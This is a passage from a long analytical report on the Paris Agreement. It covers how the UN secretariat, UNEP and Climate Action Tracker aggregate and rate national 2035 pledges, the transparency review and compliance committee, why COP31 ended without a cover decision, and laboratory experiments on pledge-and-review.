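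Cheap renewables are the easiest influence to measure, and they seem to have lowered emissions more than they raised pledges. UNEP's 2025 report projected for the first time that China's emissions would peak that year, because renewable electricity was growing faster than demand. India reached its 2030 target for non-fossil power capacity in July 2025, five years early. Yet both countries set 2035 targets that current policies would probably beat, so falling costs don't seem to lead directly to bolder pledges.

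Domestic politics has had a clearer effect on the pledges. The United States dropped its pledge after a change of government, and EU ministers themselves say they adjusted the 2040 target to reflect concerns about competitiveness.

If donors met every condition attached to the new pledges, emissions in 2035 would be only about 1.5 billion tonnes lower, according to Hooijschuur and colleagues, or roughly 3% of the expected total. Yet lack of finance is a common explanation for weak pledges in developing countries. The COP31 draft puts the costs these countries have reported in their pledges at $455–584 billion a year.

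That figure may understate the importance of finance, because a government that doesn't expect the money has little reason to write an ambitious conditional pledge. But India's case suggests that meeting a conditional target doesn't always depend on the support. India made its target of 60% non-fossil power capacity by 2035 conditional on international support, but the Tracker expects it to reach about 70% under current policies.

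The evidence that trade and geopolitical tensions affected the pledges is mainly commentary. Li Shuo, who directs the China Climate Hub at the Asia Society Policy Institute, attributes China's modest target to a slowing economy, weakening global momentum on climate and a turbulent geopolitical environment. Xi said that meeting the targets would require a "supportive and open international environment".

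These pressures may have mattered, but a small cut was under discussion before the trade disputes of 2025. That January, researchers from Chinese government institutions and leading universities proposed cutting energy-related CO2 by about 10% from its 2030 level. Carbon Brief understands that their study influenced thinking in Beijing.

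## Checking whether the pledges add up to the goal

No body under the Paris Agreement decides whether a country's pledge is good enough, so other organisations assess the pledges. The UN climate secretariat adds them up for the parties, UNEP compares the total with the temperature goal, and Climate Action Tracker, an independent research project, also rates individual countries. The latest results from the secretariat and UNEP nearly agree in tonnes, although the secretariat expects the pledges to cut emissions by 6% and UNEP by up to 15%. The main disagreements are about what to compare the total with and how much each country should cut.

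### From pledges to degrees

The UNFCCC's *Technical document* sets out the method behind the secretariat's 2025 report. Analysts first convert each target to tonnes of CO2-equivalent in 2035. If the target is a cut from a past year's emissions, they need only that year's figure. If it is a cut below a projected baseline, they use the country's own forecast. If it is set per unit of GDP, they have to choose a growth forecast, which is the first big judgment. Assuming two percentage points more growth a year for ten years raises permitted emissions by about a fifth, or more than 1 billion tonnes for a target the size of India's. Analysts usually leave out pledges that list only policies. Of the 64 parties in the 2025 report, 57 had a 2035 target that the secretariat could use.

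The analysts then convert every gas to its carbon dioxide equivalent, using newer GWP100 values than governments use in their reports, and adjust land-use emissions to match the definition in the global models. Including land makes a large difference. The November 2025 update of UNFCCC's *Nationally Determined Contributions Synthesis Report* (2025) put global emissions in 2035 at 7% below 2019 without land use and 12% below with it. Those percentages imply that about 3 billion of the nearly 7 billion tonnes in cuts would come from land, where measurements are least reliable.

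The next step is to fill gaps in what the pledges cover. If a party has no 2035 target, the secretariat assumes either that the party's emissions stay level after its last target or that they move towards its long-term target. The two assumptions give similar results. National totals leave out international aviation and shipping, so the analysts add those emissions separately. For shipping, they assume that the industry stays on course for the International Maritime Organization's goal of net zero by around 2050.

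In the November 2025 update, the total was between 45.8 and 52.0 billion tonnes, with an average of 48.9 billion. The secretariat assumes that every country hits its target exactly.

Warming in 2100 depends on emissions over the 65 years after 2035 as well as on the pledged total for that year. Suppose the pledges leave CO2 emissions at 38 billion tonnes in 2035, about 12% below today. If emissions then stay level until 2100, they cause another 1.1°C of warming after 2035, using the central TCRE. If they fall in a straight line to half that level by 2100, they cause 0.8°C, and if they fall to zero, 0.6°C. The same pledges can therefore give results half a degree apart, depending on what the analyst assumes about later effort.

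Analysts feed the extended path into a simple climate model, which reduces the climate to a few equations so that they can run it many times with different settings. The runs give a central estimate and a range. For example, Climate Action Tracker estimates 2.6°C of warming under the 2030 and 2035 targets, with a range of 2.1–3.2°C.

A change in UNEP's method can shift its warming projection as much as a year of new pledges. In 2025, UNEP lowered its projection for the pledges from 2.6–2.8°C to 2.3–2.5°C. A third of that fall came from a change in method, according to Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*. The American withdrawal was expected to cancel another 0.1°C, which left a reduction of about 0.1°C from all other pledges. In 2026, UNEP's figure rose back to 2.6°C, according to Eco-Business' *Countries' climate plans point to 2.6°C*.

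### Reconciling the 2026 results

| | UN climate secretariat | UNEP | Climate Action Tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | October 2026 | October 2026 | November 2026 |
| Mandate | The parties asked for a synthesis in 2015 and for yearly updates in 2021 | A UN agency's annual report, now in its 17th edition | None from governments |
| Result for the pledges | 6% below 2019 by 2035, or 9% with conditional targets | 11–15% below 2025 by 2035 | 2.6°C in 2100 |
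| Benchmark for 1.5°C | 60% below 2019 by 2035 | 45% below 2025 by 2035 | A peak of around 1.7°C, then below 1.5°C by 2100 |
| Individual countries | Not assessed | Checks whether G20 members are on course for their own pledges | Rated |

The secretariat's figures, from Muser Press, can be compared with UNEP's, from the summary on Desdemona Despair, once both are in tonnes. UNEP puts 2025 emissions at 58.4 billion tonnes. The secretariat's November 2025 update gives 48.9 billion tonnes for 2035, 12% below 2019, which implies about 55.6 billion for 2019.

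| Assessment | Starting level (billion tonnes) | Cut by 2035 | Left in 2035 (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretariat, headline figure | 55.6 (2019) | 6% | 52.3 |
| Secretariat, with conditional targets | 55.6 (2019) | 9% | 50.6 |
| UNEP, smaller cut | 58.4 (2025) | 11% | 52.0 |
| UNEP, larger cut | 58.4 (2025) | 15% | 49.6 |

The totals differ by at most 1 billion tonnes, well within the uncertainty. Nearly all of the apparent disagreement comes from using different base years. Emissions grew by about 2.8 billion tonnes between 2019 and 2025, so the first 2.8 billion tonnes of UNEP's cut only undo that growth.

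The match may be slightly overstated. The headline figure in the secretariat's 2025 report was the average of two cases, one with only the unconditional targets and one that also included the conditional targets. If the secretariat did the same in 2026, the unconditional targets alone would cut emissions by only about 3%.

Coverage explains why the secretariat's own figure has moved so much in a year.

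| Secretariat's estimate | Parties with new pledges | Cut from 2019 by those parties | Cut from 2019 by the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 64 | 17% | 10% |
| November 2025 | 113 | 12% | 12% |
| October 2026 | 154 | – | 6% |

The 17% figure in UN News (2025) covers only a minority of countries, which produce about 30% of global emissions, so it could easily mislead anyone who took it as a global figure. Table.Media's *NDCs 2035* (2025) reported that too few countries had submitted pledges for the synthesis to include a global emissions projection or a temperature estimate. The secretariat estimated the 10% figure separately by modelling the missing pledges. The first figures also included the Biden administration's pledge, although Insurance Journal's *UN Sees World's Emissions Falling 10% by 2035* (2025) called it unlikely to be carried out.

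By October 2026, the secretariat had 127 pledges from 154 parties (EU members share one), according to UNFCCC's *Insights from the latest UNEP Emissions Gap Report*. It had also dropped the American pledge. The change from a 12% cut to a 6% cut means about 3.3 billion tonnes more emissions in 2035. Based on UNEP's 2025 estimate, the American withdrawal probably accounts for about 2 billion of that. Much of the rest may come from the secretariat replacing its assumptions with actual pledges, such as India's.

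The Tracker had removed the American targets a year earlier, so the same event worsened its results in 2025 and the secretariat's in 2026. The International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body that also adds up the pledges, likewise treats the American commitments as abandoned in *The new round of NDCs does not imply stronger annual emissions reductions*.

If a country's target is weaker than what its current policies would deliver, the Tracker uses the policies, whereas the secretariat's method would count the pledge as written. India's pledge, for example, would allow 6.3 billion tonnes in 2035, but with the same economic growth, the cuts that the Tracker expects from current policies would leave only 4.8–5.5 billion. The Tracker's 2.6°C is therefore a projection of what happens if countries do at least what they promised, and it includes cuts from policies that the pledges didn't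 require.

UNEP and the Tracker both arrive at 2.6°C. According to the Tracker, UNEP's report uses the Tracker's data from 2025, so the two results aren't fully independent, which makes their agreement weaker confirmation of the figure.

### What happens when the benchmark moves

In October 2026, Muser Press reported that the pledges would deliver "a tenth of what's needed", and Eco-Business reported that they would deliver at most a third. Both are correct. The first figure divides the secretariat's 6% by the 60% needed, and the second divides UNEP's 15% by 45%. UNEP's 15% includes conditional targets, and including them would raise the secretariat's fraction from 10% to 15%. The rest of the difference comes from UNEP's later base year and easier benchmark.

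The usual measure of the shortfall is the emissions gap. UNEP puts it at 16 billion tonnes in 2035 for its "lowest possible" overshoot scenario, assuming countries also meet their conditional targets. The gap would have been 25 billion tonnes against the 1.5°C scenario from UNEP's 2025 report. The change of benchmark therefore reduced the gap by more than a third without any stronger pledges.

The old scenario assumed that deep cuts began in 2020, and the new one assumes they began in 2025. The new scenario allows roughly 33 billion tonnes in 2035, compared with about 25 billion in the old one. That is close to the 35 billion tonnes that the old 2°C pathways allowed, based on Muser Press's figure of a 37% cut from 2019. A government that meets today's 1.5°C benchmark for 2035 would therefore be close to the secretariat's 2°C benchmark. The new scenario makes up for the higher emissions in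 2035 with deeper cuts and large removals of CO2 later.

UNEP had good reason to change the scenario, because a plan that depends on cutting emissions from 2020 is no use to a minister in 2026. Although easier in some ways, the new benchmark requires emissions to fall faster, by 5.7% a year from 2025 to 2035, compared with 5.0% a year from 2019 under the earlier benchmark for 2030. The Tracker's pathway calls for cuts of around 4% a year until 2030 and 7% a year in the early 2030s. Compounded over the ten years to 2035, these cuts come to about 43%, very near UNEP's 45%.

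But a benchmark that starts from the present can't show how far the world has fallen behind. Year-to-year comparisons of the gap should use a fixed pathway, which UNEP's chart still allows. The old scenario is therefore better for accountability, though the new one is better for planning.

Even with a fixed benchmark, the gap is a range rather than a single number. UNEP's 45% cut is the middle of a range of 30–60%, which puts the gap between about 9 and 26 billion tonnes. The pledges fall short of even the low end. For UNEP's below 2°C scenario, the gap is 6 billion tonnes and the required cut is 24%, with a range of 9–51%. The promised 11–15% would satisfy the most lenient of those pathways, so a government could argue that the pledges are already consistent with 2°C, but it would be relying on much faster cuts after 2035.

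### Rating a single country

The global gap shows the size of the missing emissions cuts but not who should supply them. The Tracker tries to answer that by rating countries on a five-step scale from "critically insufficient" to compatible with the 1.5°C limit. It looks at a country's current policies and compares its target with two standards: the cuts that the cheapest global pathways would make inside the country, whoever pays for them, and the country's fair share. For rich countries, the Tracker also considers how much they pay towards cuts elsewhere.

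The Tracker estimates each country's fair share from published studies that apply different equity principles. Their results give each country a range of emissions levels, from strict to lenient. The Tracker then calculates how much the world would warm if every country emitted at the same relative position in its range. Suppose a country's range runs from 2 to 10 billion tonnes, and the world stays within 1.5°C only if every country is at most a fifth of the way up its range. That country's limit for the top rating would be 3.6 billion tonnes.

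This deals with the problem of each country choosing the principle that suits it. A country can also follow a respectable formula and still get a poor rating, because the formula puts it too high in its range.

India's pledge would allow 80% more emissions in 2035 than the 3.5 billion tonnes that the Tracker considers India's fair share for 1.5°C. Current policies are expected to result in 4.8–5.5 billion tonnes, still well above that share. India therefore cannot get the top fair-share rating for either its pledge or its policies, though its policies come closer.

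A simpler standard, equal emissions per person, gives a very different result. India has about 17.8% of the world's people, so its share of the emissions in UNEP's new scenario would be about 5.9 billion tonnes in 2035. The pledge would exceed that by only 7%, and current policies would keep emissions comfortably below it. Under UNEP's old scenario, India's share would be about 4.4 billion tonnes, and both the pledge and current policies would exceed it.

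The Tracker's limit is lower than either of these, which is odd because most equity principles treat India more generously than equal shares do. The most likely reason is the common position, which probably has to be near the strict end of every country's range for the world total to fit 1.5°C. Hooijschuur and colleagues use an easier test, in which a pledge only has to fit one of several allocations, and India's does, even for 1.5°C. They acknowledge that they tested only some of the possible approaches.

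A low rating for India is defensible, but it depends on the 1.5°C benchmark, the choice of studies and the rule that every country takes the same relative position. The conversion to 6.3 billion tonnes depends mainly on GDP forecasts, and anyone can check it. Ratings would be more useful if people quoted them with the estimates in tonnes.

A country's progress towards its own target is an even poorer guide to its effort. Rogelj notes that the countries on track for their 2030 and 2035 pledges have typically set targets that current trends would beat by a wide margin, so a government that promises little can look more reliable than one that promises a lot and falls slightly short.

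### The assessors as judges

The secretariat has the clearest mandate but the least freedom. It works for the governments whose pledges it adds up, relies largely on their data and reports only collective results. It also assumes that no two countries count the same carbon credit, although its technical document lists missing information on double counting as a difficulty. This caution makes its total hard for any party to reject, but the total doesn't put pressure on any particular party.

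UNEP names individual countries, and at least one has objected. The United States asked UNEP to remove US data from the 2025 report after the comment period closed, according to e-mc2.gr's *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*, a repost of the Inside Climate News article. UNEP's head, Inger Andersen, called that "obviously impossible". She was right on the substance, since a global total that left out one of the largest emitters would be useless for estimating temperature. The refusal is some evidence that UNEP is independent, though it depends on governments for money.

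The Tracker can be blunter because it doesn't answer to the parties. It has received grants from climate foundations and from the German government, whose policies it assesses. It also campaigns, and in its November 2026 summary it accuses governments of supporting the fossil fuel industry. Climate Analytics, which helps to run the Tracker, attacked UNEP's overshoot report for giving little attention to phasing out fossil fuels (*UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'*, 2026). This doesn't make the Tracker's arithmetic wrong, and its results for the global total are close to UNEP's. But it is a reason to treat the ratings with more care, because they depend most on the Tracker's own choices and no official body produces comparable figures.

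Litigants have used the ratings anyway. Six young Portuguese people sued more than thirty European states, relying on the Tracker to argue that the states' targets were too weak. The European Court of Human Rights dismissed their case on procedural grounds in April 2024, so it did not decide how much weight the ratings deserve. In the Swiss case, decided the same day, the court cited an outside estimate of Switzerland's carbon budget after the country failed to produce its own. Governments that dislike outside estimates therefore have a practical reason to publish better ones.

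Governments also quote the assessments when the results suit them. A draft decision at COP31 (UNFCCC, 2026) said that the Paris Agreement "is working" because expected warming had fallen from more than 4°C "according to some projections" to around 2.6°C. An earlier draft (UNFCCC, 2026) welcomed the secretariat's finding that countries had made good use of the first stocktake in their pledges.

The comparison with 4°C also depends on a benchmark for a world without the agreement. For its own benchmark, the secretariat used three scenarios with little or no climate policy, in which emissions in 2035 were 20–48% higher than in 2019. UNEP points out that fossil fuel use has grown more slowly than forecasters expected ten years ago, and that solar and wind power have exceeded even the most optimistic forecasts. Some of the improvement would probably have happened without the treaty, and adding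 up the pledges can't show how much.

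## Reporting, the global stocktake and the next round of pledges

UNEP and Climate Action Tracker can criticise the pledges, but governments don't have to respond. The Paris Agreement's own review process is meant to prompt a response. Countries report on their progress every two years, the global stocktake assesses their collective progress every five years, and a compliance committee contacts those that fail to submit required documents. Nobody in this process can order a government to pledge more, so it works only if governments act on what they learn.

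### Reports, expert reviews and questions

A biennial transparency report covers a country's emissions, progress towards its NDC, adaptation to climate change, and support for climate action, according to *Lessons learned from the first Biennial Transparency Reports* by PATPA, an international partnership on climate reporting. The first reports were due on 31 December 2024, and the second are due on 31 December 2026.

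Technical experts then check whether each report follows the agreed methods and recommend improvements. Suppose a country promised to emit no more than 98 Mt and reports 90 Mt. The experts can question how it calculated the 90 Mt, but they can't say that 98 Mt was too easy a target.

The next step is a peer session, in which other governments question the country in writing and then at a meeting. Every party must take part, even one that hasn't reported. If a report is a year late, the UN climate secretariat arranges for the country to attend the next available session.

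The July figures below come from the *Report on the 17th meeting* (2026) by the Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee (PAICC). The November figures come from the UNFCCC's draft cover decision for COP31.

| Stage of the first round | July 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports submitted | At least 133 | 140 |
| Expert reviews | 84 | 112 |
| Parties in the peer session | 49 | 80 |

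Six weeks before the second reports were due, 28 of the first reports had not had an expert review, and 114 of the 194 parties had not taken part in a peer session. The second round of sessions starts at the end of 2027. The two sessions in 2026 each had room for 37 parties. At that rate, a full round would take more than two and a half years. Reports are due every two years, so the backlog will grow unless the sessions get bigger.

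The treaty puts pressure on individual countries mainly through the risk of embarrassment, and delay weakens that pressure. A minister may not worry much about questions on an old report if a newer one is already out. The committee has stressed that expert reviews need enough funding, and it welcomed changes that sped up the June 2026 session.

### How the stocktake works

The stocktake has three stages. The secretariat first collects information, including countries' reports and pledges, IPCC assessments and written submissions. In the technical assessment, experts and government delegates discuss the evidence over several meetings, and the two chairs write up the findings. Governments then negotiate a political decision at the annual conference.

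The parties' rules limit the stocktake to collective progress and bar its outputs from focusing on individual parties. In 2023, every government could therefore agree that the world was off course without accepting that its own pledge was part of the reason. Without this restriction, the parties might not have agreed on any finding, and outside groups can still single out countries. But the restriction keeps the official process from addressing which countries should do more.

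Governments have protected the restriction since then. At the 2025 conference in Belém, the Brazilian presidency proposed "guardrails" for talks on contested issues, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 13 November 2025* (2025). These included no finger pointing, keeping NDCs nationally determined and leaving the second stocktake's mandate unchanged. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Bonn Highlights* (2026) reports that in June 2026 delegates still had different expectations about how to run the second stocktake.

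Few of the second reports will have had an expert review when written submissions to the second stocktake close, because the reports are due only two months earlier.

### What the first stocktake changed

The 2023 decision called for the world to triple renewable energy capacity and double the rate of energy efficiency improvements by 2030. It also called for a transition away from fossil fuels, a first for a COP's main decision, according to European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026). Like the temperature goal, these aims are global, with no set share for each country. The decision asked countries to contribute in ways they determine themselves.

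UN News' *World enters ‘new era’ of climate action* (2025) reports that 88% of the countries with new pledges had incorporated the stocktake's outcomes, which is the most quoted evidence that governments listened. The figure covers only the 64 parties that had submitted pledges by September 2025. It is weak evidence of influence, because the rules require each country to specify how the stocktake informed its pledge, and a government could comply by adding a paragraph to a target it had already chosen.

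The stocktake decision asked parties to revisit and strengthen their 2030 targets by the end of 2024, where necessary to align with the temperature goal, but few did. It also encouraged targets for 2035 that cover the whole economy and all greenhouse gases, and China adopted its first such target in 2025. But the secretariat estimated in October 2026 that the pledges would cut emissions only 6% below 2019 levels by 2035, or 9% with conditional targets, compared with the 60% that its 1.5°C benchmark requires. The stocktake may have influenced which emissions the pledges cover, but there is little sign that it made the cuts much deeper.

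Follow-up was slow. According to C2ES, the 2023 decision set up three processes: a yearly dialogue on how countries were using the stocktake in their pledges, a United Arab Emirates (UAE) dialogue on carrying out the stocktake's outcomes, and an effort to improve the next stocktake. C2ES reports that the parties didn't agree to launch the UAE dialogue until Belém, nine months after the new pledges were due.

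Belém was also the first conference at which governments could respond to the total of the new pledges. In Perry World House's *Reflections from COP30*, a contributor who had helped negotiate the 1992 Convention set three tests for the conference. One was whether it would respond robustly to the shortfall, and the contributor concluded that it had not.

### What the compliance committee can do

The compliance committee has twelve members, ten from the UN's five regional groups and one each for small island states and the least developed countries. According to C2ES's *Mobilizing Paris Agreement compliance in the “Era of Implementation”* (2026), it can take up an issue in four situations:

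- a country refers itself
- a country misses a mandatory step, such as submitting an NDC or a transparency report, or taking part in the peer session
- a country's reports contain "significant and persistent inconsistencies" with the reporting rules
- many countries have the same problem, which the treaty's rules call a systemic issue

The committee can talk to the government, help it find money or expertise, and recommend an action plan. It can also issue a finding of fact for a missed submission, but it can't impose a penalty. It needs the country's consent to act on inconsistent reports, and it has not yet settled which inconsistencies count as "significant and persistent". In July 2026, some members volunteered to work on criteria.

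Most of the compliance committee's work so far has been chasing late documents. In 2025 it opened 208 cases, 171 of them about missing NDCs, according to UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026). It sent letters and reminders and offered consultations. By July 2026, the number of parties without a new NDC had fallen to 45.

C2ES credits the committee with a significant increase in compliance. The letters probably helped governments that were short of staff or data, and the committee has since written a guide to the help available. But many countries, including China, would probably have submitted before the Belém conference anyway, so the committee probably caused only part of the fall from 171 to 45. Twelve parties had not answered any of its messages by July. The committee planned to invite them to its September meeting, according to Changemakr Asia's *Quarter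 of countries still missing UN climate plans 18 months after deadline* (2026).

A country whose new pledge is late still has a target, because its older pledge still applies. The committee found that all 194 parties had an NDC in force in July 2026. Late pledges mainly make it harder to estimate the world's emissions in 2035.

A weak pledge is a bigger problem for the temperature goal than a late one, but it isn't on the committee's list. The committee writes to a country whose pledge is six months late, even if the pledge is strong, but it doesn't write to a country for submitting a weak one. This fits poorly with the International Court of Justice's view that the treaty also sets standards for a pledge's content.

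### Why COP31 ended without a main decision

COP31 was due to end on 20 November 2026 but ran until 22 November, making it the longest COP in history. It was the first since 2009 to end without a cover decision, the political text in which governments sum up a conference, though the treaty doesn't require one.

Das (2026) reports in *COP31 ends with no major deal* that the draft, called the Antalya Pact, reaffirmed the 1.5°C goal but accepted that warming would exceed it. The draft aimed for electricity to supply 35% of the world's final energy use by 2035 and for carbon capture to reach billions of tonnes. It left out the transition away from fossil fuels, which all the parties had accepted in 2023.

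The EU rejected the draft mainly because of that omission. Its climate commissioner, Wopke Hoekstra, called the outcome "a step backwards on science and ambition", according to The Brussels Times' *EU rejects COP31 decision, citing failure to address science and fossil fuels* (2026). The European Parliament's researchers say the EU also objected to the prominence of carbon capture in a text that didn't mention fossil fuels, a combination that some people saw as permission to keep burning them. The researchers blame Russia and a group of oil exporters led by Saudi Arabia for blocking any mention of fossil fuels.

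Chatterjee and Kung, writing for Third World Network, blame the EU. They say it threatened to walk out and pressed for the text to include a "roadmap" for the transition. The roadmap was a voluntary project of the Brazilian presidency, and governments had refused to endorse it in Belém. Many developing countries were ready to accept the pact even though they thought it weak on finance and on the EU's carbon border charge. One complained that European countries were demanding a fossil fuel phase-out while turning to Africa for gas. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) also reports that developing countries were frustrated over a proposed $120 billion target for adaptation finance, which the conference left undecided.

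The European Parliament's researchers count more than 130 parties that refused to adopt the draft, while Chatterjee and Kung count more than 100 developing countries in groups that didn't support the roadmap. Since there are fewer than 200 parties, at least 30 must appear in both counts. Some of these may have wanted a mention of fossil fuels but not the roadmap, and others may have disagreed with their own negotiating group. Carbon Brief names only the EU, the UK and "several climate-vulnerable nations" as rejecting the pact in the final hours.

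Who is to blame depends partly on what the EU was asking for. If it wanted only the 2023 wording, the countries that refused were retreating from something they had already agreed to. If it insisted on the roadmap, they could fairly object that a voluntary project doesn't belong in a formal decision without everyone's consent. The available accounts suggest it pressed for both.

The lost text was not very important for the pledges. It would have urged countries to try to exceed their targets and would have set up a high-level discussion of overshoot. The reporting deadlines still apply, and the second stocktake opened as planned. Ireland's environment minister, Darragh O'Brien, told parliament that the missing text should not define the whole conference, which had also reached decisions on finance, adaptation and other matters (VoterConnect.ie, *COP31*, 2026).

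The failure to agree on some ordinary agenda items may do more harm. The parties put off guidance on what features an NDC should have and a decision on renewing their programme for discussing emissions cuts. Two one-year initiatives from Belém, meant to help countries carry out their pledges faster, were also due to finish at COP31, according to C2ES's *Reflections on Key Mitigation Ambition Outcomes from COP30* (2026). Governments may therefore have fewer formal settings for discussing emissions cuts before the stocktake's technical assessment begins in June 2027.

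### Repairing the path from review to pledge

More money for expert reviews and larger peer sessions would fix the backlog in reporting. These are the easiest repairs because they don't require governments to change their minds. In *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery*, the UN climate chief, Stiell (2026), also promises a stronger evidence base that tracks commitments by companies and other non-government groups.

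Turning the evidence into a decision is harder because a few countries can block a text that most others support. Majority voting would remove that veto, but the parties have never agreed on a voting rule. At COP31 they also failed to agree on an agenda item about how they make decisions, so the need for consensus is blocking changes to the process itself. Stiell proposes more modest changes, such as planning across several conferences and giving host governments more advice from the secretariat.

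The EU intends to seek reform of the summits while relying more on smaller coalitions, according to Euronews' *EU pushes to overhaul UN climate summits after COP31 collapse* (2026). Coalitions can act without the countries that object. In Antalya, for example, about 80 countries signed a separate pledge on the 35% electricity target. But oil exporters can stay out of a coalition on fossil fuels, and its success depends heavily on their production.

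Even when a stocktake decision is strong, countries still have to reflect it in their pledges. The European Union proposed that one of the Belém initiatives examine how far NDCs had taken up the first stocktake and feed the results into the second. That would check what governments say about this themselves, at least collectively. C2ES's *Considerations and Recommendations for the Belém Mission to 1.5* warns that simply pressing countries for bigger promises is losing credibility and might lead some to hold back ambitious pledges. It recommends putting more effort into carrying out the stocktake's global targets.

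C2ES has a point that helping countries such as China and India build wind and solar power faster may cut more emissions than arguing over the percentages in their pledges, which their policies are already likely to beat. But global targets for renewables, like the temperature goal, don't make any country responsible for a set share, so somebody still has to compare what each country does with what the world needs.

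If every NDC had to include a forecast of emissions under existing policies, anyone could compare the target with that forecast and see whether it required new effort. Governments would still choose their own targets. The parties have two more conferences, in 2027 and 2028, to agree on such a rule by the end of the second stocktake. Governments would then have about 15 months to apply it before the next pledges are due on 11 February 2030, the deadline given by the compliance committee.

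## Testing whether pledge and review raises effort

Repairing the review process is worthwhile only if governments do more when others examine their pledges. Researchers have looked for this effect in laboratory games, expert surveys and the record since 2015. In the main laboratory test, players under review set higher goals but contributed only slightly more, if at all. Outside the laboratory, nobody has separated the treaty's effect from the effects of cheaper technology and domestic policy.

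### Two theories of voluntary pledges

Suppose a cut in emissions would cost a country $100 and prevent $300 of climate damage worldwide. If only 5% of that damage would have fallen on the country itself, it would pay $100 to gain $15. A self-interested government would make only the cuts that cost less than they save at home. Before the Paris talks ended, the economist Scott Barrett (2015) applied this free-rider problem to them and argued that, in theory, the review process is "cheap talk" and shouldn't affect behaviour. If so, voluntary pledges would stay close to what each country would have done anyway.

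*Catalytic Cooperation* (Hale 2020) argues that the bigger obstacle is often that countries have no incentive to start. Climate action can bring local benefits as well as global ones, some countries want to act more than others, and early action can make later action cheaper. Suppose solar power costs $60 a unit and coal power $50, but one country values cleaner air at $15 a unit. That country will build solar even if no other country does. If its orders bring the cost of solar down to $48, other countries will switch even if they don't care about the climate. Hale calls the Paris Agreement a "catalytic" institution, one that works by changing what countries want over time.

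Most of the largest emitters pledged no more for 2035 than their current policies would probably deliver, which fits Barrett's theory. Brazil, Britain and Canada pledged more, which the theory can explain only if they don't intend to deliver. But China and India are building wind and solar power faster than they promised, as Hale's theory would predict for a technology that keeps getting cheaper. Both theories could be partly right, with effort growing mainly outside the pledges.

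### A laboratory version of pledge and review

Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, tested pledge and review on 195 students in Germany, who played in groups of five. Each player had five black poker chips worth €0.10 each and 15 red ones worth €1 each. Each contributed chip, black or red, paid €0.05 to every member of the group. If the group contributed 50 or fewer of its 100 chips, everyone lost €20. Above 50, each extra chip cut the chance of that loss by two percentage points.

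The black chips represent cheap emissions cuts and the red ones expensive measures such as removing CO2. Once a group has contributed more than 50 chips, each additional red chip returns €0.45 to its owner and €2.25 to the whole group. The chip costs €1, so contributing it benefits the group but loses its owner money.

The players chose a group target, announced individual pledges and then contributed in two rounds. Neither the target nor the pledges were binding. In three of the four versions, players also graded one another on the German school scale after the pledges, between the two rounds or at the end, depending on the version. Everyone saw the average grades, which had no effect on the payout.

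Review had its clearest effect on the targets. Players proposed an average target of 79 chips without review, and about 13 more when grading came after the pledges or at the end. Pledges rose too, but contributions didn't change significantly in any version. Contributions rose most, by 19%, when grading came at the end. That increase lowered the average chance of catastrophe from 84% to 62%, but it could plausibly have been random variation (P = 0.112). The experiment had only nine or ten groups in each version, so it could also have missed a real effect of moderate size.

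Grading did little to solve the problem of free riders, whom Barrett and Dannenberg defined as players who gave five or fewer chips in the first round. The six least successful groups had an average of 1.7 free riders each, while the eleven most successful had only one in total. When cooperative players saw others holding back, they gave less in the second round.

Students playing for a few euros are a poor substitute for governments, which answer to voters and plan over decades. The players could also see exactly what everyone had contributed, whereas countries express their pledges in different ways. In one respect, though, the laboratory review was stricter than the real one, because players could mark someone down for pledging too little, while the Paris Agreement does not allow governments to ask whether another country's pledge is adequate.

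Two other experiments found problems with the pledges themselves, according to the literature review in the OECD's 2025 report *The Paris Agreement at Ten Years*. Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim found that people usually joined a voluntary agreement and kept their promises, but promised too little to make much difference to emissions. Gallier and Sturm tested a ratchet that required each contribution to be at least as high as the last. Players contributed less at first to avoid being locked into high contributions later. A government that expects to have to raise its pledge every five years has a similar reason to start low.

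### When nobody knows where the danger point is

Players in the poker-chip game knew that the danger point lay somewhere between 50 and 100 chips, but not exactly where. In earlier games, the same researchers had found that most groups contributed enough to avoid the danger point when they knew exactly where it was, but that cooperation collapsed when they didn't.

The payoffs in the 2016 game show why. Suppose the danger point is known to be 75 chips, and four players have already contributed 60 between them. The fifth player can save €20 by adding 15 chips, which cost €10.50 and return €0.75, so even a selfish player would contribute. If the danger point could be anywhere from 50 to 100, the same 15 chips reduce the risk by only 30 percentage points. That reduction is worth €6 on average, which together with the €0.75 is still less than the cost, so a selfish player would keep the red chips.

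Climate negotiators are closer to the second situation. Governments chose 1.5°C and 2°C as limits. But scientists can't say exactly how much warming would set off the most dangerous changes, so no government can be confident that its own cuts will determine whether those changes happen.

A chosen goal might still help by raising expectations. In the 2016 game, groups that set the maximum target of 100 chips contributed 70 on average, compared with 59 for the others. But those groups may have had more cooperative players to begin with.

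### Individual pledges or a common commitment

In *Focusing climate negotiations on a uniform common commitment can promote cooperation*, Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021) compared three ways of negotiating. Groups of four players with different resources and interests decided how much to invest in a shared project. In one version, each player chose an individual commitment, as under the Paris Agreement. In another, the players had to agree unanimously on a separate amount for each of them, as governments tried to do for Kyoto. In the third, everyone proposed a minimum investment, and the lowest proposal applied to all who took part.

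| What players negotiated | Investment with enforcement | Investment without enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Individual commitments | 45% | 34% |
| A separate amount for each player | 48% | 34% |
| One minimum for everyone | 83% | 52% |

The percentages are shares of the investment that would have been best for the group. The common minimum did best because it made commitments reciprocal. A player who raised the lowest proposal also raised what everyone else had to invest, and never had to invest more than the lowest amount anyone else proposed. Even without enforcement, the common minimum produced more investment than individual commitments did with enforcement.

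Groups that negotiated separate amounts reached agreement only 43% of the time. When Schmidt and Ockenfels gave all the players identical resources and interests, negotiating separate amounts worked as well as the common minimum. The difficulty was therefore getting unequal players to agree on shares, and governments have also failed to agree on how to share the carbon budget.

A later experiment by Hofmann, Kyriacou and Schmidt (2022), *A Model United Nations Experiment on Climate Negotiations*, simulated climate talks with members of Model United Nations associations, and its results also favoured a common commitment. Neither experiment shows that the method would work among nearly 200 countries. Under a lowest-proposal rule, a single reluctant member can reduce everyone's commitment to almost nothing.

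### Which pledges countries keep

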